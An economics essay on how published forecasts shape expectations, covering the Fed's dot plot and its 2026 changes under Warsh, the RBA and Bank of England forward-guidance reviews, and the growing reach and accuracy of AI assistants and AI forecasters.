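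Before each release, the New York Fed asks financial firms what they expect the median dot to be. The firms answer about nine days ahead, and the surprise, S, is the actual median minus the surveyed one. For the market-implied path, D'Amico and colleagues used overnight index swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever the overnight rate turns out to be. The fixed rate shows roughly what traders expect, and the researchers could match it to the exact dates on the chart. They then estimated

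ΔM = α + βS + γC + ε

where ΔM is the change in the market-implied rate around the release. C is how far that rate had already moved between the survey and the day before the release, since investors may have changed their minds in those nine days. If investors ignored the dots, β would be 0. If they treated the dots as firm commitments, it would be 1.

The estimate was 0.22 using the whole day and 0.20 using a 30-minute window around the release. So when the median was 25 basis points higher than expected, market rates rose by about 5 basis points. The short window excludes the chair's press conference and other news that day, but it includes the committee's statement, which is released at the same moment as the chart. Some of the rise may therefore be a reaction to the statement.

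The whole-day response depended on how far ahead the dots looked:

| Date the dots refer to | Rise in the market rate after a 25-point surprise (basis points) |
|---|---|
| End of the current year | 4.8 |
| End of the next year | 8.5 |
| End of the following year | 5.0 |
| End of the year after that | 2.5 (could be zero) |

A higher dot, like an FOMC statement, can reflect either a stronger outlook or a tougher policy. D'Amico and colleagues separated the two by controlling for surprises in the officials' growth and inflation projections, measured against a Bloomberg survey that began in 2017. Both surprises moved market rates, but the coefficient on the dots fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. It would have dropped to zero if investors had used the dots only to learn about growth and inflation. Investors seem to have also learned how the Fed would respond to a given economy. D'Amico and colleagues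 concede that the dots may also reveal things about the economic outlook that surveys don't cover, such as how unsure officials are.

They then tracked both forecasts each quarter until the forecast date. The two moved towards each other, with the market forecast moving more. A year ahead, the market forecast closed about 27% of the gap in a quarter and the median dot about 10%. If the median for a date two years away comes out 25 basis points above expectations, for example, the market forecast might rise by 5 at first. On the central estimate, it would then keep rising for about two quarters, and both forecasts would end up about 18 basis points above the market forecast's starting level.

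The figure of 18 is much less certain than the figure of 5. The 90% confidence bands widen to about 40 basis points, so the final rise could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the central estimate. The equation for the market's quarterly changes explains only 2% of their variation, which is roughly what one would expect in a market where anyone who could predict the changes would trade on them.

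### Three explanations for the convergence

The two forecasts have to converge, because both must match the actual rate when the date arrives. But they met almost three quarters of the way from the market's old forecast to the dots, and there are three possible reasons.

One explanation is that officials know more than investors about how they will react to inflation, and the rate would have ended up 18 points higher even if the Fed had never published the chart. Another is that the chart itself influences the rate. It may be partly self-defeating, because higher expected rates make loans more expensive today, which slows the economy and weakens the case for raising rates. Publication can also push the rate up, if officials see that investors now expect a rise and go along with it to avoid upsetting the markets. The third explanation is that officials keep to what they have published because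 they would be embarrassed to abandon it.

The 30-minute window gives good evidence that the release itself, chart and statement together, moved expectations, because bad economic news that built up over weeks can't explain a jump in those minutes. Researchers can use the growth and inflation projections to separate what investors learned about the economy from what they learned about the Fed. But neither method shows whether the policy rate would have been different without the chart. The record would look the same whether the Fed had foreseen its own decisions or felt trapped by its forecasts. Researchers studying ratings could use the municipal rescaling of 2010, which changed grades without any news about the borrowers, but the dots have no equivalent because the Fed has never published one at random.

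### Old dots and slow forecasters

Private forecasters have good reason to follow the dots. In *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (2026), Engstrom, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found that at many horizons the dots had smaller errors than the consensus of private surveys, standard statistical models and several measures taken from market prices. But the Fed updates the chart only once a quarter, and an inflation report can make it outdated within days.

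Engstrom tested whether forecasters allow for this. Let D be the last published dot, and N the best forecast once the latest news is included. A forecaster who gives the old dot a weight w publishes

F = wD + (1 − w)N.

The error, N − F, equals w(N − D), and the forecaster's move from the old dot, F − D, equals (1 − w)(N − D), so the error is w/(1 − w) times the move. A forecaster who gives the old dot no weight makes errors unrelated to it. One who gives it half the weight makes errors as large as the move. If the June dot was 3.6% and later news justifies 4%, a forecaster who gives the dot half the weight says 3.8% in August, which is 0.2 points too low.

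Engstrom found that errors in survey forecasts were systematically related to the gap between current forecasts and the previous dots, even after he controlled for economic conditions and other known predictors of forecast errors. The relationship was weaker for forecasts taken from market prices. He concludes that official guidance can make private forecasts more accurate on average but slower to absorb news.

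People who are slow to change their minds might produce a similar pattern, because their own forecasts from last quarter were probably close to last quarter's dots. D'Amico and colleagues found that investors were slow to accept new dots, while Engstrom found that forecasters were slow to abandon old ones. Both can be true if people adjust slowly to everything, in which case the chart causes less of the delay.

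### Morris and Shin on public signals

*Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, explains why sensible people might put too much weight on a public forecast. In its model, each person wants to guess an unknown number correctly but also wants to be close to everyone else's guess, like a trader whose profit depends on what other traders will pay. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees the same public one. The public estimate helps people predict both the number and the other guesses, so they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

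Let α be the precision of the public estimate, meaning one divided by its average squared error, and β the precision of each private estimate. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching one another. The weight that people give the public estimate is

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

Someone who cared only about being right would set r to zero and give the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). The table applies the formula to an invented chart, with r at 0.75 and the private estimates' average squared error set to 1. The stale chart's typical error is twice that of a private estimate, so its precision is a quarter as high.

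| Public forecast | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error if weighted correctly | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chart | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Stale chart | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| No chart | | | | 1.00 |

The fresh chart improves people's forecasts, but the stale one makes them worse than they would be with no chart. If the chart is fresh for half of each quarter and stale for the other half, the average error is about 0.97, slightly lower than with no chart. Engstrom describes the same combination of better forecasts on average and worse ones when the dots are old.

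Many readers took Morris and Shin's paper as a case for central bank secrecy. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that their own formulas favour openness in most realistic cases. Under those formulas, making a public forecast slightly more precise does harm only if private information is at least eight times as precise, and a public forecast at least as precise as private ones is always better than none. Engstrom's comparison suggests that new dots are precise enough to be better than none, since they had smaller errors than the surveys. The stale chart in the table fails only the comparison with publishing no forecast. A slightly fresher chart would reduce the error, which is a reason to update the chart more often before considering abolishing it.

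The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other's actions. Woodford objected in 2005 that the result depends on this assumption, and that if coordination is valuable in itself, more precise public information always helps. When the Fed wants lenders and firms to act together in a slump, coordination is the purpose of its guidance. The case for silence is therefore stronger in ordinary times than when interest rates are at zero.

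### Warsh's first meeting

Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor chosen by President Trump, became chair in May 2026. At his first rate-setting meeting, on 17 June, the committee kept its rate between 3.50% and 3.75%. It also cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 and removed all guidance about future rates, according to ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026). Warsh encouraged his colleagues to submit dots but submitted none himself. He set up five task forces, one of them to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot and press conferences.

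*Weekly Update*, a newsletter about the Fed, gives the other eighteen officials' views of the rate at the end of 2026:

| Projected policy rate | Officials |
|---|---|
| Below the range of 3.50% to 3.75% | 1 |
| Within that range | 8 |
| 0.25 points higher | 3 |
| 0.50 points higher | 5 |
| 0.75 points higher | 1 |

The two middle dots were at 3.625% and 3.875%, so the median was 3.75%, a rate neither official had projected. The Fed rounded it to 3.8%. If Warsh had submitted a dot, the median would have been 3.625% had he projected no rise and 3.875% had he projected one. Those medians differ by 25 basis points, and a surprise of that size moves the market by about 5 basis points.

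Warsh gave his main reason at the press conference (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). He said market prices are probably the most important information central bankers have, but they are useless if investors are only "reflecting back what we've said". He wants investors to study the economy instead of the Fed. Bernanke and Woodford had warned in 1997 about central banks that set policy by market forecasts, and Morris and Shin made a version of Warsh's argument in 2005. With the fresh chart in the table above, people give private information a weight of only 20% in their forecasts, which makes it five times harder to detect amid the other noise in prices than it would be with no chart.

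The evidence gives Warsh partial support. On the day a surprising dot was published, investors moved only a fifth of the way towards it, so they were far from simply copying it, although they moved much further over the next two quarters. Engstrom's evidence that expectations stay close to old dots is also weaker for market prices, which Warsh cares about, than for surveys.

Saphir reports that Warsh has also long argued that guidance locks policymakers into a path whatever the data show. Tim Mahedy, a commentator who has seen the Fed's process from the inside, agrees, writing in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026) that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts". The 2026 dots are a counterexample. In March all nineteen officials projected a year-end rate within or below the then-current range. By June half of those who submitted dots projected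 a rise, and in September the committee voted unanimously for one. If the March dots delayed the rise at all, they did so by less than six months.

The third complaint is about the quality of the forecasts. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth, because the Fed has been a bad forecaster for some time. This is compatible with Engstrom's result, since the dots can be poor forecasts and still be better than the alternatives investors would be left with if the Fed abolished them.

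### The critics and the bond market

George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told the Associated Press that the Fed's guidance has calmed markets and so lowered borrowing costs. He expected less guidance to raise mortgage rates by perhaps a quarter of a percentage point, because investors who know less about the Fed's plans want more interest for holding long-term bonds. On 4 February 1994, under Alan Greenspan, the Fed surprised investors with its first rate rise in five years, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 2.4%.

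William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, links the problem to the number of meetings. He argued that a committee that meets often has less need to explain itself because its next decision is never far away. Under a calendar released on 12 November, the committee will meet eight times in 2027, but one meeting will be for strategy, with no vote on rates. From 2028 it will vote only six times a year. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair when Warsh was a governor, said markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never mentions, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). The Fed might then have to move its rate in larger steps or call emergency meetings.

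The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.43% to 4.49% on the day of the June meeting and fell back the next day. The two-year yield, which follows expected Fed policy more closely, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the day after. Share prices fell by 1.2%. The larger and more lasting rise in the two-year yield suggests that investors mostly expected higher policy rates. If they had mainly wanted more interest to compensate for the uncertainty, the ten-year yield should have risen further and stayed up.

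The new dots were an obvious cause of that expectation, but probably not the only one. Bloomberg's *Fed's Warsh Signals Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates* (2026) reported that markets "took to heart" the officials' projections. But if D'Amico and colleagues' average response applied, a rise of 11 basis points would need a surprise of about 55 basis points, and typical surprises are between 12 and 26. Investors may have reacted more strongly than usual because the chart was almost the only guidance left. They may also have reacted to the shorter statement, to Warsh's vow to bring inflation down or to other news.

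### From September to December 2026

The committee held its rate again in July, by nine votes to three. Long-term yields then rose, and the economist Robin Brooks thinks this forced Warsh to sound tougher on inflation in August at Jackson Hole, the Fed's annual conference. In *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* (2026), Brooks describes a bond market already under strain, with the Treasury having announced unusual purchases of its own bonds a few weeks earlier. If he is right, Warsh avoided giving a signal at his press conferences but had to give one in a speech once yields rose.

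On 16 September the committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point, the first rise in three years. The new dots pointed to further rises, and Warsh again submitted no dots (Bureaucracy Times, *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not*, 2026). The minutes showed that most officials expected another rise before the end of the year (Barrett, *Fed minutes show most officials expected another rate hike before year's end*, 2026). In October the committee held the rate, though two members voted for an immediate rise.

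Investors have had little trouble predicting the Fed's next move. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reported on 18 November that investors put the odds of a December rise at nearly 95%. Minutes released that day showed that nearly all officials expected a quarter-point rise, while two had raised the possibility of a half-point one. Christopher Waller, a governor, argued on television that morning for half a point. Warsh has withdrawn his own forecast and the committee's shared guidance, but eighteen other officials still publish dots and many give speeches. The Fed has therefore tested only what happens when its chair says little, not when the whole central bank does.

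Even that test is hard to interpret. A war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, and officials' median forecast for inflation at the end of 2026 rose from 2.7% in March to 3.6% in June. Bond yields would have been volatile under any chair. A better test would compare how yields move on different days. If Warsh is right, yields should respond more to reports on jobs and prices and less to Fed announcements. If his critics are right, yields should become more volatile on days of Fed announcements, and long-term yields should include a lasting premium. Separating either effect from the oil shock will take several more quarters of data.

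The committee will announce its next decision and publish a new dot plot on 9 December. Warsh said in June that he would not be surprised to see a new communications framework, including changes to the projections, by the end of the year. By late October he was hedging about when the task forces would report, and Mahedy thought the deadline looked ambitious.

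## Two central bank forecasts under review: Australia's 2024 guidance and the Bank of England

The Fed's task force on communications is still at work, but Australia and Britain have already finished reviews of forecasts that went wrong. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) said in 2021 that it did not expect to raise its interest rate until 2024 at the earliest, but raised it in May 2022. The Bank of England failed to foresee the surge in inflation that began in 2021. In 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to examine how it makes and publishes forecasts.

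### How a condition became a date

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the RBA cut its policy rate, the cash rate, to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until Australia was making progress towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay within its 2% to 3% target. It also set a target for the yield on three-year government bonds and offered banks cheap three-year loans. The three-year yield fell by 24 basis points on the day of the announcement. In its November 2022 *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, the RBA concluded that nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the guidance, because the measures reinforced one another.

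The wording changed as the pandemic went on:

| Date | Condition for raising the rate | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Progress towards full employment, and confidence that inflation will stay within 2% to 3% | Some years away |
| November 2020 | Actual inflation sustainably within 2% to 3%, which would need materially faster wage growth | At least three years away |
| February 2021 | Unchanged | 2024 at the earliest |
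| July 2021 | Unchanged | Not before 2024, in the central scenario |
| November 2021 | Unchanged | Likely to take some time, with a rise before 2024 possible |

Each version of the guidance included a rule for raising the rate and a forecast of when the economy would satisfy it. If inflation picked up early, the rule allowed an early rise. Shorter retellings gave the date without the rule. In November 2021 a retail bank's commentary, Bank of Melbourne's *RBA Paves the Way for Earlier Rate Hikes* (2021), described the guidance as being "that rates would not be raised until 2024". By the time the rate rose, many borrowers believed the RBA had broken a promise.

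In its review, the RBA accepts much of the blame. A date is easier to remember than a set of economic conditions, and officials kept repeating "2024". The bond target also pointed to 2024, because it covered a bond that matured in April of that year. If the RBA had shortened its forecast, investors would have stopped believing in the bond target. The board also considered describing the uncertainties more fully, but feared that this would "muddy" the message of support. It didn't say publicly what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. When a reporter referred in February 2021 to a pledge, the governor, Philip Lowe, replied that he had not pledged anything.

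Investors stopped believing the 2024 date well before most households did. By early November 2021 they expected almost four rate rises in 2022. Lowe said the latest data and forecasts did not warrant a rise in 2022, according to investingLive's *Remarks by RBA governor, Philip Lowe*, but the first rise came six months later.

By November 2022 the RBA had raised the cash rate from 0.1% to 2.85%. If a lender passed on the whole increase, a household with a A$600,000 variable-rate loan paid an extra A$16,500 a year. Borrowers who had fixed their rate were protected until the fixed period ended. The policy that misled some borrowers had encouraged others to fix, because the guidance and the bond target made fixed loans unusually cheap. This helped fixed loans reach almost 45% of new housing lending at their peak.

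The forecast was probably also partly self-defeating, because cheap credit speeds up a recovery, as in the Fed example. In its review, the RBA did not try to separate this effect from the effects of global supply problems and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which would have raised Australian inflation anyway.

### An apology and two reviews

Lowe at first defended his statements by pointing to their caveats. In late November 2022 he apologised before a Senate committee to people who had taken out home loans because of the guidance. AFR's *Lowe apologises for interest rate guidance* (2022) called the apology unprecedented. The statements did include caveats, but a forecaster who speaks to millions of borrowers has to consider what will reach them. The RBA's review found that the conditions had been too complicated even for commentators, many of whom thought the board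 had adopted a target for wages.

Under the review's new rules, guidance will normally be qualitative and short-term, and its conditions will refer to inflation and unemployment instead of wages. At times the RBA will give no guidance. It will not publish a forecast of its own rate, although it will state the rate path its economic forecasts assume. It may still give stronger guidance when the rate is near zero, preferably without dates and after studying a range of scenarios.

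The New Daily (2022) summarised the change by saying the RBA would be "more vague". Vague guidance is less likely to mislead a borrower but is also harder to check. Lowe had to apologise because anyone could compare the 2024 guidance with the rate rise in May 2022. Outsiders can still judge the RBA's view of the economy from its published forecasts of inflation and unemployment, though few households would read them.

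Most large central banks made similar mistakes:

| Central bank | Expected first rise | Actual first rise |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | March 2020: not for at least a year | October 2021 |
| Canada | April 2021: second half of 2022 | March 2022 |
| United States | Early 2021: after 2023, on the median dot | March 2022 |
| Sweden | November 2021: some time in 2024 | April 2022 |
| Australia | February 2021: 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
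| Euro area | November 2021: unlikely in 2022 | July 2022 |

Only New Zealand's guidance held, and it covered the shortest period. That supports the RBA's preference for short horizons. However, a one-year promise does little to lower three-year borrowing costs, which the RBA was trying to reduce.

The missed date also strengthened calls for an outside inquiry, according to CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022). The government appointed Carolyn Wilkins, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, and the Australians Renée Fry-McKibbin and Gordon de Brouwer to conduct one. Their 2023 report, *An RBA fit for the future*, found that the board lacked the expertise to challenge the governor and his staff effectively. It recommended a separate, more specialised board for interest rates, with fewer, longer meetings, a press conference after each one and votes published without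 names. The RBA began holding eight meetings a year and regular press conferences in 2024, and the new board took over in March 2025. The government did not extend Lowe's term when it ended in September 2023.

The RBA's own review mostly changed what the bank tells the public, while the outside panel's review changed who decides and how closely they question the staff. A specialist board might have asked in 2021 what would happen if inflation rose early, the case the RBA later admitted neglecting.

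### Britain's 7% threshold

The Bank of England had tried guidance without a date eight years earlier. In August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor, its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) said it intended to keep its policy rate, Bank Rate, at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) lists three "knockouts", any of which would end the commitment:

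- the MPC thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher 18 to 24 months ahead;
- people's expectations of medium-term inflation drifted away from the 2% target;
- the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat it could not otherwise contain.

Like the Fed's 6.5%, the 7% was a threshold and not a trigger. The MPC chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood and statisticians seldom revise it much.

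The Bank expected unemployment to stay above 7% until the summer of 2016. City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that the Bank brought that date forward by 18 months in November 2013. In December the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, expected the rate to reach 7% in the second quarter of 2015 (*Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee*, 2013). The Bank of England (2014) recorded in May 2014 that the rate had already fallen below 7% by February.

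Stronger growth explains only part of the miss. In November the Bank had raised its growth forecast by 0.2 points for 2013 and 0.3 points for 2014, too little to bring forward the date of reaching the threshold by a year and a half. The Bank's larger mistake was overestimating growth in output per worker. If output grows by 2.5% and output per worker by 1.5%, employment grows by about 1%. If output per worker does not grow, employment has to grow by 2.5%, and unemployment falls much faster. The Bank had said in August that it was very unsure about productivity growth, yet it tied its guidance to the unemployment rate, the number most sensitive to it.

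The MPC kept its promise despite the missed forecast, since it did not raise Bank Rate until November 2017. But the guidance lasted six months instead of about three years. The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules* reported that Carney replaced it in February 2014 with a looser statement about using up spare capacity in the economy. That June he suggested rates might rise sooner than investors expected, then sounded more cautious. At a hearing of Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Labour MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", The Independent reported.

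The British and Australian cases suggest that tying a forecast to a condition protects the forecaster's credibility better than tying it to a date, but only if the public hears the condition. Britain's condition was a single number that newspapers could print, while Australia's required a judgment only the board could make, that inflation was "sustainably" within a range.

### The forecast errors of 2021 to 2023

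British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how staff reran their models with actual energy prices. Energy prices accounted for about half of the error, and other global factors for most of the rest.

In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the MPC, argues that it is strange to call the forecast a failure. The Bank had assumed the energy prices that markets expected, and nobody knew that Russia would invade Ukraine. This is a good defence of the forecast for the peak, but it does not cover the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth, which were still too low after the energy shock was known. The evaluation also found that the Bank had predicted too much unemployment since 2015.

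According to the evaluation, the average outside forecaster did no better than the Bank over the past decade. That comparison may make an influential forecaster look better than it is, since others may copy its forecasts, as American forecasters seem to stay close to the Federal Reserve's old interest rate projections. The evaluation also found that simple statistical models did not beat the Bank, which is more persuasive because those models extrapolate from past data without using the Bank's forecasts.

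### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke and his assistant spent three weeks at the Bank in late 2023, conducted about 60 interviews and compared its practices with those of six other central banks. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) made twelve recommendations. Bernanke found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened to a similar degree, so he did not attribute the errors mainly to the Bank. The most serious problems he found were in its tools. Some software was out of date, and staff did by hand work that should have been automated. The main economic model, COMPASS, assumed that people would always expect inflation of 2% in the long run, so inflation in the model tended to return to target. Staff also built each forecast by adjusting the last one, which can hide a deeper change in the economy.

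His other main criticism was of the central forecast, the single most likely path for the economy that the Bank published each quarter. It assumes that Bank Rate will follow the path implied by market prices, whether or not the MPC expects this. Woodford had criticised the same practice. Readers learned to infer from the forecast what rate the MPC thought was needed. Suppose traders expect a rate of 4.5% in two years, and each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation by half a point. If the Bank then forecasts inflation of 1.5%, traders can infer that the MPC would need a rate of only 3.5% to reach its 2% target. Once they expect 3.5%, the next forecast shows inflation of 2%, and the Bank has moved the market to 3.5% without publishing that number.

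Taylor calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem", the same problem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied in 1954. It gets worse when the market-implied path includes compensation for risk as well as expectations. The assumed rate is then too high, so the model predicts too little inflation, and the forecasters have to assume extra spending to bring inflation back to 2%. Taylor thinks this contributed to the errors between February 2025 and February 2026, when the extra spending did not appear and inflation and activity repeatedly came in below forecast.

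Bernanke wanted the MPC to give the central forecast less prominence and to warn readers clearly whenever it disagreed with the interest rate path the forecast assumed. He also wanted the MPC to publish scenarios, which are forecasts based on other assumptions. A scenario with higher energy prices, for example, would help readers understand the Bank's reasoning by showing how the economy might react and, ideally, how the MPC would respond.

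Bernanke also recommended dropping the fan chart, whose coloured bands widen around the forecast to show the range of likely outcomes. The full fan is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. He thought the charts had weak foundations and that the public paid little attention to them. Taylor disagrees, because removing the chart doesn't reduce the uncertainty and can make the central forecast look more precise than it is.

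### What the Bank has adopted

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the changes, and the Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) shows the latest practice.

| Recommendation | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish scenarios | Adopted |
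| Give the central forecast less prominence | Partly adopted: it is now a "reasonable baseline" that most of the MPC accepts, but it still assumes the market-implied path |
| Drop the fan chart | Not adopted: the chart remains, but its shape now reflects only past errors |
| Examine forecast errors | Adopted, with a first public report in January 2026 |
| Rebuild models and software | Under way |

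The Bank's use of scenarios was first seriously tested in April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain. The Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenario A assumed that energy prices would follow futures prices and that weak spending would stop the shock from spreading to other prices. In that scenario, inflation would peak a little above 3.5% at the end of 2026, according to Reuters (2026). Scenario C assumed that energy prices would be much higher and that wages and other prices would respond strongly. Scenario B lay between them.

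The format kept the conditions attached to the numbers, at least at first. Reuters' summary gave scenario A's assumptions before its inflation forecast, whereas the Australian condition was often left out. But this is only one example, and Reuters writes largely for financial readers.

Taylor points out that the three scenarios changed energy prices and the response of wages together, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed. Combining three energy paths with three strengths of wage response gives nine cases, of which the Bank had published only three. He also argues that scenarios cannot show what is most likely, and that if the Bank does not say, someone else will. Readers may take the middle scenario as the forecast.

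The Bank brought back a central projection in July. In November it published a central projection and two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and the other with weaker demand. It now expects inflation of about 5% in mid-2027, well above the peak in April's scenario A. Anyone who had followed energy prices could see that A's assumptions had failed, which is harder to see with a single forecast whose assumptions few people read. The report also shows what simple policy rules would imply for Bank Rate in each case, which gives readers an idea of how policy might respond without committing the MPC to a path.

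### Countries that publish a rate path

Bernanke considered the bolder step of having the MPC publish its own forecast of Bank Rate, but he called the change "highly consequential" and left it for later. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised the reactions of economists who follow the Bank and found that they had discussed the idea extensively. Taylor favours a rate path that staff produce with a model, as in Sweden. He answers the objection that the MPC's nine members could never agree on a path by pointing out that Swedish and American policymakers disagree too.

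New Zealand has published a path for its policy rate since 1997, Norway since 2005 and Sweden since 2007. Investors follow these paths only in part. The RBA's review cites research, including a 2022 paper by Boris Hofmann and Dora Xia, that found guidance moves short- and medium-term yields more than long-term ones. In a 2015 paper, Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's Riksbank, found that investors sometimes expected rates close to the bank's path and sometimes ignored it. In September 2011 the path showed the rate rising over the next few years while investors expected it to fall, and the Riksbank began cutting it three months later.

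New Zealand's central bank used to publish a rate path with some of its announcements and only a written statement with the others. Gunda-Alexandra Detmers, Özer Karagedikli and Richhild Moessner reported in 2018 that market interest rates reacted in much the same way to both. If that holds elsewhere, a central bank that declines to publish a path, as the RBA has, will give up less influence than one might expect. Publishing a path does not make the forecast accurate either. Sweden's central bank published one, then raised its rate about two years earlier than its path had indicated, within days of Australia's increase.

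### Standing checks on central bank forecasters

A central bank's forecasters work under a legal mandate. In Britain, the Bank of England Act of 1998 makes the MPC responsible for price stability, and the finance minister sets the target each year in a remit letter. In the 2013 letter, the minister asked the MPC to consider the kind of guidance it then adopted, and the inflation knockouts kept that guidance subordinate to the 2% target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The mandate covers inflation itself, so a central bank can forecast badly without breaching it.

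Legislators can also question the forecasters in public, as they did with Carney in 2014 and Lowe in 2022. MPC members are individually accountable for their votes, and since November 2025 the minutes have included a paragraph from each member explaining their vote. Hearings usually happen after a forecast has done harm, but they can lead to an admission that a written report would soften.

Published forecast evaluations, such as the Bank's report of January 2026, provide a more systematic check. Bank staff wrote the report, so they were judging their own institution's work. They also released their code, which lets outsiders repeat the tests.

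During quiet periods, officials stop speaking publicly about policy just before a decision. The Fed's quiet period starts on the second Saturday before a meeting and lasts until the Thursday after it. This prevents one official from moving markets with a stray remark, but also stops officials from correcting a mistaken impression. In June 2022 a bad inflation report came out during the quiet period, and many investors learned from a newspaper that the Fed might raise its rate by more than it had signalled.

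Finally, central banks restrict who can see a decision or forecast before its release. Bernanke needed special permission to attend the MPC's policy meetings, and his research assistant could not join him. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 after admitting his part in a 2012 leak of confidential information to a financial analyst.

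## AI assistants and AI forecasters as influential predictors

Rating agencies and central banks publish most of their predictions to everyone at once, and economists have studied the effects for decades. AI systems mostly give their predictions to one person at a time. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and gives advice in conversation. Much of that advice contains a prediction, such as whether mortgage rates will fall or which washing machine will last. An AI forecaster is a more specialised system that gives probabilities for precisely stated events.

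### Reach

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in the summer of 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. It had reached 900 million weekly users in late February, and it reported around then that use of ChatGPT for search had nearly tripled in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). By July, AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, also had more than a billion monthly users (Free Press Journal, *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*). These numbers can't be added together, because many people use several of the products. Few central bank statements reach so many people. When the Fed changed its inflation strategy in 2020, surveys found that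 hardly any more households than usual had heard news about monetary policy.

An AI assistant can have many users without having much influence, since many of them only want a recipe or a tidier email. But some consult an assistant just before they spend money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

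### Forecasting skill

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

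Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, while superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, still compares AI systems with professional forecasters, so its results do not rely on an old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of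 the top ten places in the website's open summer contest in August.

AI forecasts are also quick and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that a new research project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At that price, a company or a well-off household can order a forecast for a single decision, which no rating agency could offer.

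These systems can match the experts without having any information that the market lacks. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Fed's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

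An AI forecaster that copies the market can still be influential, because it passes the market's view, including its mistakes, to people who would never look up interest rate futures. If those people then trade on the forecast, prices will partly reflect forecasts that were based on market prices. A central bank that consults the market would then learn less from it, the problem Bernanke and Woodford described in 1997.

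### Who acts on AI forecasts

Some investors already trade on AI forecasts. Alexander met a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another whose portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. These returns are compatible with the ForecastBench results, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while a benchmark scores a forecaster on every question.

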